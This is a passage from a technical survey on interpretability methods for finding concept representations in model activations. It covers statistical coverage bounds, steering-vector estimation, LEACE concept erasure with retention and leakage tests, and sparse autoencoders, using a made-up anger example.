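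Even a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1 makes the 3,000 prompts equivalent to only about 97 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 3 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because a run without failures has no variation from which to estimate $\rho$.

Templates are common in this research. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to generate contrast pairs for traits such as formality and politeness, and evaluates the vectors on 50 separate prompts, which include changes of topic and genre. Even if a vector worked on all 50, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 6 per cent. For a failure that depends on genre, the relevant $n$ would be the number of genres.

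The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues didn't use templates, but the same reasoning applies to its 1,200 stories per emotion. If the topic determines how the model represents anger, $n$ is 100 and the best possible bound is about 3 per cent. If the genre determines it, $n$ is 1 and the bound is 95 per cent. Nobody knows beforehand which property matters, so reporting the number of topics, genres and writers would be more informative than reporting the number of prompts.

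### Estimating what is still unseen

If a researcher can sort prompts into kinds, the sample itself gives an estimate of what is missing. Let $f_1$ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once among $n$ prompts. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next prompt will be of a new kind is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 12 kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 prompts, the estimated chance that the next prompt shows a new kind is 1.2 per cent. The method counts kinds seen only once because a sample with many of them has probably missed other rare kinds. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

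A justification follows from the formula for missing a context. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, then $n$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p_k)^n$, and the draw after that is of this kind with probability $p_k$. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected chance of something new. *Forking* (2026) states the identity that connects this sum to the count of singletons:

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1}.$$

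On average, the estimate is correct for a sample with one fewer prompt, a negligible difference, but it can be inaccurate in a single sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is a little over $0.6/n$. For 1,000 prompts, this means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points in the worst case, although the error is usually smaller when there are few singletons.

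A related method estimates how many kinds are missing. With $S$ kinds seen so far, $f_1$ of them once and $f_2$ twice, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}.$$

If the 1,000 prompts contained 40 kinds, with 12 seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimated total would be 51, so at least about 11 kinds would probably be missing. Together, the missing kinds would account for around 1.2 per cent of prompts.

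A prompt can also belong to several kinds at once, for example if it is angry, sarcastic and in French. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that a formula of the same form works here, but it estimates the expected number of new kinds in the next prompt instead of a probability.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of text. If every distinct text is its own kind, all 1,000 prompts are singletons and the estimate is 100 per cent. If all angry texts are one kind, the estimate is zero. Less extreme choices matter too. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) sorts the same recordings from wearable sensors first by activity, then also by the sensor's tilt, and finally by the intensity of movement as well. The number of kinds rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the share of the data in kinds with too few examples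 rose with it. A coarser definition can make a small sample seem to cover almost everything. *TensorFuzz* (2018) cites an experiment in which 25 random images were enough to activate nearly all the neurons in a classifier for handwritten digits.

No published work seems to apply the Good-Turing estimate to a language model's internal activations. The closest uses concern text. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much a model knows beyond what its answers have revealed, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adapts the estimate to facts that occur once in training data. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used web searches, a language model's suggestions and an automatic prompt optimiser to collect short fragments that improve a prompt. They then used the formula for $\hat{N}$ to estimate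 how many useful fragments they had not found. They stress that the result covers only what those three sources would eventually produce.

For activations, two prompts would naturally count as the same kind if the model represents the concept the same way in both. One could compute the activation difference for each contrast pair and group pairs whose differences have a high cosine similarity. But single differences are noisy. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 behaviours in a small Llama 2 model. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, many pairs had differences nearly at right angles to the average difference. A strict threshold would put almost every pair in its own group, and a loose one would merge distinct forms. The method may still be worth trying, with results reported for several thresholds.

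The Good-Turing estimate also fails when draws repeat. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes a process that produces every item at least twice in a row. Only the items at the two ends of the sample can then appear just once, so the estimate is at most $2/n$ even when something new is quite likely to come next. Near-copies from a language model could have the same effect. A balanced design also does this. The emotion study used each of its 100 topics equally often, so no topic appears just once and the estimate for unseen topics is zero, even though other topics exist.

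### Saturation curves

Many researchers skip these estimates and instead plot a result computed from more and more prompts, stopping when it no longer changes. One version plots the number of kinds seen so far. The curve's expected slope after $n$ prompts is the probability that the next prompt yields a new kind, so the curve contains the same information as the Good-Turing estimate and depends just as much on how a kind is defined.

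The more common version plots the direction. Braun computed a vector from 500 contrast pairs for each behaviour and compared it with vectors from random subsets. For most behaviours, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. (This is slightly flattering, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs and a subset of all 500 would score exactly 1. Comparing two separate halves, as Henry did, avoids the problem.)

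Such a curve will flatten whatever the prompts leave out. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the average difference over everything the source could produce, and $s$ the typical distance of a single pair's difference from it. The error in an average of $n$ pairs has a length of about $s/\sqrt{n}$, and in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of it is at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. The cosine between the estimate and $\mathbf{v}$ is therefore roughly

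$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/(n\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2)}},$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Contexts that the source never produces do not appear anywhere in this formula. A flat curve shows that more prompts *from this source* won't move the vector.

Braun's other results show that a vector can stabilise after a few prompts and still depend heavily on the type of prompt. He made seven types of prompt for each behaviour by adding an instruction, adding five worked examples, or including the answer in the prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour from different types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Vectors from the types without an answer converged fastest, and with 10 pairs most had a cosine above 0.95 with their own 500-pair versions. Yet the cosines between vectors from these types were only 0.32 to 0.44. Some of the disagreement may not concern the concept. Braun points out that producing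 an answer and continuing after one require different computations, which explains some of the gap between prompts with and without an answer. The vectors were also about equally good at steering, and tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, computed language vectors from 1,000 sentences per language from FLORES, a collection of parallel translations, and found that far fewer sentences gave nearly the same directions. When they used the vectors to steer models on questions about local culture, accuracy for individual places rose by at most 1.5 percentage points and fell in some configurations. Several Spanish-speaking regions shared one Spanish vector, so more FLORES sentences could not have captured the differences between them.

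More prompts from one source reduce noise. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors made from more examples steered better and remained usable at greater strengths.

Whether a curve levels off also depends on which measure it plots. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from activations, on 5 million to 500 million tokens. The quality of the reconstructed activations levelled off early. But in one Gemma model, the share of features that closely matched a feature from the largest run rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Someone who plotted only reconstruction quality would have stopped too soon to get a reproducible dictionary.

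### Draws from the wrong distribution

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, are estimating an average over a distribution they can't access, and seldom report how uncertain the estimate is. Writing prompts by hand adds a bias that writing more of them doesn't reduce. If a context makes up a share $p$ of real use but a share $q$ of the prompts a writer thinks of, the chance that $n$ prompts all miss it is $(1-q)^n$, which doesn't depend on $p$. Suppose 5 per cent of angry messages are of a kind that the writer would produce once in 10,000 attempts. Then 3,000 prompts have a 74 per cent chance of missing that kind, even though the $3/n$ bound would suggest that nothing above 0.1 per cent is missing.

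Hand-written prompts aren't independent either. A person who has just written an angry email to a landlord may well write another to an airline, or may deliberately avoid doing so. Filtering by agreement between models, as Henry did, gives cleaner data but removes borderline cases, where a model may represent the concept differently.

Researchers can come closer to meeting the assumption by sampling real text at random, such as conversation logs. But then they have to find the concept in it, usually with a classifier. Suppose the classifier marks 300 of 30,000 messages as angry, and a person reads 300 of the rest, chosen at random, and finds no anger. The upper bound on missed messages is still 1 per cent of the 29,700 unmarked ones, or 297, so the classifier could have missed about as many angry messages as it found.

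## Reducing activations to a direction or subspace

Two researchers can start with the same activations from a good sample of prompts and still arrive at different representations of the same concept, because every method of reducing activations to a direction or subspace keeps only some of the information.

Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations that average $(0,0,0)$ when anger is absent. Anger shifts them by $(2,0,0)$ in stories, by $(0,2,0)$ in dialogues and by $(0,0,2)$ when a character hides it. Each coordinate also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher has 100 contrast pairs, 90 from stories and 10 from dialogues, with no cases of hidden anger.

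### Difference of means

For pair $i$, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. With matched pairs, the difference of means $\mathbf{v}$ is the average of $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ over the $n$ pairs. Without the noise, $\mathbf{v}$ in the example is $0.9\,(2,0,0) + 0.1\,(0,2,0) = (1.8,\,0.2,\,0)$. As with the two speakers earlier, the rarer form almost vanishes. The cosine of $\mathbf{v}$ is 0.99 with the story direction, 0.11 with the dialogue direction, and 0 with the direction for hidden anger.

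Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that if one vector has to move every activation without the concept to its partner with the concept, the difference of means gives the smallest mean squared error. They add that this doesn't guarantee a good result for every example. In the made-up model, the squared error is 0.08 for each story and 6.48 for each dialogue.

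Shifts can also cancel completely. If half the pairs moved by $(0,2,0)$ and the other half by $(0,-2,0)$, the average would be zero. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a network that generates particle-physics data, also criticizes averaging because large responses from individual pairs can cancel.

Researchers don't always have matched pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to take the average over examples with the concept and subtract the average over the whole dataset. If a share $p$ of the dataset has the concept, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$ are the averages with and without it, the result is

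$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \big(p\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ + (1-p)\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_-\big) = (1-p)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-).$$

This vector is shorter than the difference of means but has the same direction, so the substitute changes only the strength of steering. The choice of the remaining examples matters as much as before.

When the differences point in different directions, a researcher can average only those that point in similar directions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tests this by finding the largest set of instruction pairs whose directions all have pairwise cosines above 0.7. The benefit depended strongly on the model, and in a quick pilot test only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept looked worth the effort. In the made-up model, this method would keep the 90 stories, drop every dialogue and return $(2,0,0)$. That result may suit someone who wants a steering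 vector, but someone studying how the model represents anger would be more interested in the ten discarded pairs.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the probability that an activation $\mathbf{h}$ comes from a text with the concept as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}.$$

Logistic regression chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the number $b$ that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Researchers then use $\mathbf{w}$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, as the concept's direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure after rescaling every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance.

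The result keeps whatever helps to tell the classes apart. It can differ a lot from the difference of means, because a classifier gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for other reasons. Linear discriminant analysis, a closely related classifier, has a formula that shows this adjustment:

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_W^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-).$$

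Here $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much activations with the same label vary in each direction. If they vary equally in all directions, $\mathbf{w}$ points along the difference of means. Otherwise, it tilts away from the directions with the most variation.

That tilt can make an accurate classifier's weights a poor guide to where the model represents truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) considers a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. Suppose truth lies along $(1,0)$ and the unrelated feature varies strongly along $(1,1)$. To ignore the unrelated feature, the best classifier uses a direction close to $(1,-1)$, which is 45 degrees away from truth. In the paper's experiments, directions from the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had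 more influence on the model's output.

In the made-up model, the tilt helps. The angry activations spread out along the line between stories and dialogues, and the discriminant formula corrects for this spread. With equal numbers of texts with and without anger, it gives a direction proportional to $(0.81,\,0.41,\,0)$, which raises the cosine with the dialogue direction from 0.11 to 0.45. Logistic regression has no such formula, but it also gives dialogues extra weight because it would otherwise misclassify them.

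### Accuracy on the same mix

The usual check is to classify new prompts. Suppose the researcher scores each activation along the chosen direction and places the cut-off halfway between the average scores with and without anger. The noise level then determines how often the classification is right:

| | Difference of means | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Angry stories detected | 98% | 97% |
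| Angry dialogues detected | 9% | 54% |
| Hidden anger detected | 4% | 4% |
| False alarms on texts without anger | 4% | 4% |
| Accuracy on new prompts from the same mix | 93% | 94% |
| Accuracy if the three families are equally common | 67% | 74% |

Because nine tenths of the angry prompts are stories, the direction reaches 93 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts even though it misses most angry dialogues. It flags prompts with hidden anger no more often than prompts without anger. On the same mix of prompts, the two methods differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, although one detects six times as many angry dialogues as the other.

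A breakdown by family would reveal the problem with dialogues using prompts the researcher already has, but it can't reveal anything about hidden anger.

Separation along the line does matter for other purposes, such as steering. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along the steering vector. But that result only requires most of the examples to be well separated.

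### Principal components of the differences

No single direction can represent two forms at right angles without mixing them, so the alternative is a subspace. One way to find it is to compute the matrix

$$\mathbf{C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^{\top}$$

and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions along which the differences are largest in mean square. Opposite shifts can't cancel here, because the calculation squares them. In the made-up model without noise,

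$$\mathbf{C} = 0.9\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&4&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3.6&0&0\\0&0.4&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component is the story direction and the second is the dialogue direction. The summary now includes both, although the dialogues make up a tenth of the sample. The eigenvalue for hidden anger is zero. The third coordinate of these recordings contains only noise, so no method can recover the hidden-anger direction from them.

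This decomposition is *uncentred*. Textbook principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, and the result is quite different:

$$\mathbf{C} - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.36&0\\-0.36&0.36&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only remaining component, along $(1,-1,0)$, separates angry stories from angry dialogues instead of angry texts from calm ones. Adding it to an activation would strengthen the story form of anger and weaken the dialogue form. Im and Li point out that the method also fails in a simpler case, where every pair has exactly the same difference, because nothing varies after centring and the first component is undefined. This is the easiest case for the difference of means.

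How much harm centring does also depends on the order of the two texts in each pair. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which made the method popular for language models, takes between 5 and 128 pairs, scales the differences to equal length, computes the first component and then uses the labels to decide which end of it means "more of the concept". If the order within each pair is random, about half the differences change sign, their average is close to zero, and centring does little harm. If the text with the concept always comes first, centring removes the shift the researcher is looking for. A methods section that mentions only "PCA on the differences" doesn't specify which order was used.

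Im and Li compared the methods by steering a small Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The difference of means gave the highest accuracy on all seven. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, it reached 90 per cent, compared with 82 for a classifier's weights and 68 for the first principal component of the differences. In their plots, the examples with and without the behaviour differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component. These results are good evidence about which single vector to add to a model, but they provide little evidence about how many forms of the concept that vector leaves out, because the test questions had the same format as the training questions.

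Noise makes it harder to recover a rare form. With the same noise in a model with 4,000 dimensions, 100 pairs would not be enough to find the dialogue direction among the components. The minimum would be about 6,250 pairs, according to a standard result on noisy matrices, if the form makes up a tenth of the sample and the noise is equal in all directions. So the number of prompts matters for the summary even when the sample includes every relevant family.

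Differences in real models can be as scattered as in the example. *MAST* (2026) sorted the steering directions for each of four visual tasks in multimodal models into five clusters. In the distance and depth tasks, directions from different clusters of the same task were nearly at right angles. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits such differences with a small learned dictionary. The resulting vectors changed the model's output more consistently than the difference of means, although part of the gain came from filtering out poor candidates.

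### LEACE

Another group of methods comes from *concept erasure*, which changes activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. One use is to stop a model that predicts people's professions from relying on their gender. Erasing a concept requires deciding which part of the activations represents it. If a classifier can still detect the concept afterwards, some of its representation was outside the part that was removed.

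*LEACE* (2023) introduced the most widely used method of this kind, whose name is short for "least-squares concept erasure". It has a closed form, so it needs no iterative training. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula comes down to

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{v}}\;\mathbf{v},$$

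where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations and $\mathbf{v}$ is the difference of means. The fraction measures how much of the concept an activation contains, and it does so along $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{v}$, which is the direction of the linear discriminant. The formula then subtracts that amount along $\mathbf{v}$. LEACE therefore combines two of the earlier methods, with the classifier's direction for reading and the difference of means for removing. For a concept with $k$ values, it removes up to $k-1$ directions.

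The transformation is guaranteed to give the activations exactly the same mean for every value of the concept, on the data used to fit it. No linear predictor of the concept can then do better on those data than a constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the loss in logistic regression are convex. By convexity, a linear predictor's average loss on the examples with a given value of the concept is at least its loss at their mean. Since the mean is the same for every value, the predictor makes the same prediction at each mean, and always guessing that prediction does at least as well as the predictor.

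Among all transformations of the form $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$ with this property, LEACE changes the activations least in mean square. Removing the component along $\mathbf{v}$ also makes the means equal, but it usually changes the activations more. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the two methods give the same result for standardised activations, which have zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

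Erasure methods differ in how much damage they do, and this can change a study's conclusion. The LEACE paper erased information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between features. Erasing random directions had no effect. A researcher with only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

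The guarantee applies to averages over the whole fitting set, so it can hold while a minority form survives. In the made-up model, LEACE changes the average shift from $(2,0,0)$ to about $(0.11,\,-0.21,\,0)$ in stories and from $(0,2,0)$ to about $(-0.96,\,1.89,\,0)$ in dialogues, and leaves hidden anger at $(0,0,2)$. The story and dialogue shifts average to zero when weighted 90 to 10, as the guarantee requires. But a classifier trained on dialogues alone would be right about 98 per cent of the time, the same as before the erasure.

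He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this can happen whenever the concept's shifts in two subgroups point in different directions, and they found it in vision models. In one test, they used LEACE to erase information about whether a chest X-ray shows a chest tube, which is common in patients with a collapsed lung. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new patients, a classifier also given the diagnosis scored 0.77 at identifying which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube.

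Some of that comes from nonlinear information, which LEACE isn't designed to remove, but linear classifiers also scored 0.61. They still scored 0.56 and 0.53 in the two diagnosis groups when He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same activations that the classifiers later received, so estimation error can't fully explain their performance.

### Why the guarantee stops at the fitted data

LEACE computes $\mathbf{v}$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ from a sample. The class means are slightly different on new data, so subtracting the old estimate leaves a small difference between the classes that a new probe can learn. He et al. show that the squared size of this difference, measured after rescaling the activations to equal variance, grows with $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. Ten times as many examples from the same source reduce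 it about tenfold. If the new data come from another family of prompts, the true means differ, and a larger sample from the old family doesn't help.

He and colleagues also ran LEACE on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. The linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on average, and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE's formula makes the linear probe fail on the fitting data, so that failure is not evidence of successful erasure.

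### Retention and leakage

To find out whether a subspace contains all the linear information about a concept, it isn't enough to look inside it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure both sides. *Retention* is how accurately a probe can read the concept from inside the subspace, and *leakage* is how accurately a probe can read it from what lies outside. Their test uses three sets of labelled examples with no overlap:

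1. Estimate the subspace from the first set and write it as a projection $\mathbf{P}$. If the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, $\mathbf{P}=\mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top}$. LEACE gives its own projection, which is usually not at right angles.
2. On the second set, train one probe on the part inside the subspace, $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}$, and another on the part outside it, $(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})\mathbf{h}$.
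3. Measure the accuracy of both probes on the third set. The first accuracy is the retention and the second is the leakage.
4. Compare them with the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation and with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Ideally, retention matches the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation, and leakage is no better than guessing. Earlier studies of erasure often fitted the subspace and trained the probes on the same data, which guarantees that LEACE's leakage looks no better than guessing. Probes can also overfit, so they need to be tested on a third set.

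Both numbers are accuracies rather than shares of the information, so they needn't add up to 100 per cent. They are also hard to compare across concepts, because guessing is right about half the time for two genders and much less often for 28 professions. If the probe on the whole activation does badly, low leakage means little, because there was little information to leak.

### Gender and profession in BERT

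Naowarat and colleagues first applied the test to BERT, an older language model that turns a text into vectors but doesn't write replies. They used short biographies with labels for two genders and 28 professions, and one activation per biography. The table gives percentages:

| Concept and method | Retention | Leakage | Whole activation | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 53.5 |
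| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 99.1 | 53.5 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 74.7 | 30.0 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 74.7 | 30.0 |

The two methods retain gender equally well. But removing the direction found by logistic regression barely reduced how accurately a new probe could read gender from what remained. Measuring only retention would therefore have suggested that a single direction captures gender in BERT, when the rest of the activation also contains enough information to read it.

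This happens because logistic regression finds a good direction for reading the concept, but removing that direction leaves differences between the class means in other directions, which a new classifier can use. In the made-up model, removing the discriminant direction leaves an average shift about 0.63 long, which lets a linear classifier sort 78 per cent of the texts correctly. LEACE instead removes the difference between the means. The other methods that Naowarat and colleagues tried fit the same pattern. For profession, linear discriminant analysis had the same retention as LEACE (76.0), but its leakage was 63.0, compared with 30.0 for LEACE. A method that removes the same mean differences without LEACE's adjustment for correlations had the same leakage as LEACE, but its retention was 72.0.

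Removal can be repeated, but this can take out more dimensions than necessary. An earlier technique trains a classifier, removes its directions, trains another classifier on what is left, and so on. When the LEACE paper tested this technique on parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and a classifier still did better than guessing. LEACE had to remove only 17 dimensions to prevent that. When 360 dimensions are gone, it is hard to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour has anything to do with parts of speech.

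Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a subspace with high retention may be only one of several that retain the concept equally well. Researchers often study the shape of such a subspace, for example whether related professions lie close together in it, and the answer might be different in another of these subspaces. Naowarat and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions about shape only if leakage is also low.

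LEACE's results also have weaknesses. After LEACE erased gender, a classifier could still predict it with 58.6 per cent accuracy on new biographies, five points above guessing. In versions of BERT trained further to predict professions, the accuracy was 68.5 per cent. Erasing profession also removed information about gender, and the error in predicting gender from what was left rose from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent. With logistic regression, the error stayed at 0.8 per cent. The subspaces for gender and profession overlap, so removing all the linear information about one also removes some about the other.

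### Speakers in HuBERT

In BERT, all three sets contained the same two genders and 28 professions. Naowarat and colleagues also tested new values of a concept, using HuBERT, a model that processes recorded speech. They fitted a subspace that identifies the speaker on 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on recordings of 40 others. The last column of the table shows the error in identifying speech sounds from the same subspace, so a high number means the subspace contains little besides the speaker's identity.

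| Speakers used for fitting | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Error for speech sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| None (whole activation) | 768 | 80.0% | – | 12.2% |

All of these subspaces come from LEACE. Guessing would identify 2.7 per cent of the speakers. On new speakers, the subspace from 40 speakers retains far less information about the speaker than the whole activation does, and probes can read more of that information outside the subspace than inside it. When the researchers instead fitted the subspace on the same 40 speakers that the probes had to identify, retention was nearly optimal and leakage fell to the level of guessing.

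Using 1,172 speakers but keeping 40 dimensions raised retention by 12 points and still left leakage at 39.7 per cent. Adding dimensions helped much more, but a subspace with 700 dimensions is over nine tenths of the whole space, and speech sounds are almost as easy to read from it as from the full activation. Erasing those 700 dimensions also tripled the error for speech sounds in the remainder, from 12.2 to 36.6 per cent.

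Results were better for speech sounds, whose 39 categories were the same in all three sets. The sounds could be identified with 82.6 per cent accuracy from LEACE's subspace, compared with 87.8 per cent from the whole activation. But leakage was 29.6 per cent, well above the 7.8 per cent for guessing, so the guarantee didn't hold on new recordings even with a fixed set of labels.

HuBERT is a speech model, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages or number of dimensions in a language model. But the same geometric limit applies to both. The average activations of 40 speakers differ from one another in at most 39 directions, however many hours of speech each speaker records. Similarly, three prompt families with one average shift each can give at most three directions, however many prompts each family contains. Naowarat and colleagues expect similar difficulties for any concept with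 an open-ended list of values, such as faces or the world's languages. Animals in a language model would be another case.

The HuBERT experiment is a looser parallel for a concept like anger. Different speakers are different values of one concept, whereas stories and dialogues are different contexts for the same value. A model might well represent anger in a new context along directions the researcher already has. The HuBERT experiment doesn't show whether this happens, but a researcher can find out by running the same test with the data divided by prompt family instead of at random.

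In the made-up model, suppose the researcher reports the plane containing the story and dialogue directions. If all three sets are random draws from the original mix, the plane passes, because retention is as high as for the whole activation and leakage is 50 per cent, the same as guessing. If the second and third sets instead contain equal numbers of texts with hidden anger and texts without anger, retention falls to 50 per cent and leakage rises to 98 per cent. The researcher needs labelled examples of hidden anger to train and test the probes in this second case, so they have to suspect that hidden anger might be different before the test can show it.

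## Learning features from activations without labels

Researchers can collect activations from a large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text and let an algorithm find the directions that recur, rather than writing labelled prompts for each form of anger they suspect. The usual algorithm is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. If a model represents hidden anger separately, the dictionary might include an entry for it even if no one thought to look for it, though the result still depends on the texts.

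### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a long list of numbers, one for each dictionary entry, or *feature*. The *decoder* multiplies each number by that feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the results:

$$f_i(\mathbf{h}) = \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

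A feature is active if its number is above zero. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\Big[\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The factor $\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$ prevents training from shrinking the penalty by making the numbers small and the directions long. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest numbers.

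Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35 per cent, may contain information about some concepts.

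The loss contains no labels, but $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}$ is an average over the activations used in training, which come from texts that somebody chose. Suppose a concept shifts an activation by a length $s$ along a direction at right angles to everything else. Without a feature for it, the error is $s^2$. With a feature active at strength $f$, the cost is $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. If the concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, having the feature lowers the loss by

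$$p\,\big(s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2.$$

The number of features is limited, so training favours concepts that are common or produce large shifts. In the made-up model from the previous section, every form of anger produces a shift of length 2. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature for any of them lowers the loss by 2.25 each time that form occurs, but angry stories are nine times as common as angry dialogues. If we ignore noise and offsets, a one-feature dictionary learns the story direction, and a two-feature dictionary learns both the story and dialogue directions. Hidden anger never occurs in the recordings, so adding a feature for it wouldn't lower the training loss, however large the dictionary is.

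This still improves on the difference of means, because it keeps the two forms separate instead of blending them. But the dictionary doesn't indicate that both features represent anger, so the researcher has to notice it.

### Web text and chat data

A 2024 experiment shows how much the choice of texts can matter. Researchers trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, from a few features of each dictionary.

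It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to beat one feature from the chat dictionary. The most important chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The most important web features were much harder to connect with refusal. One was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and another at line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

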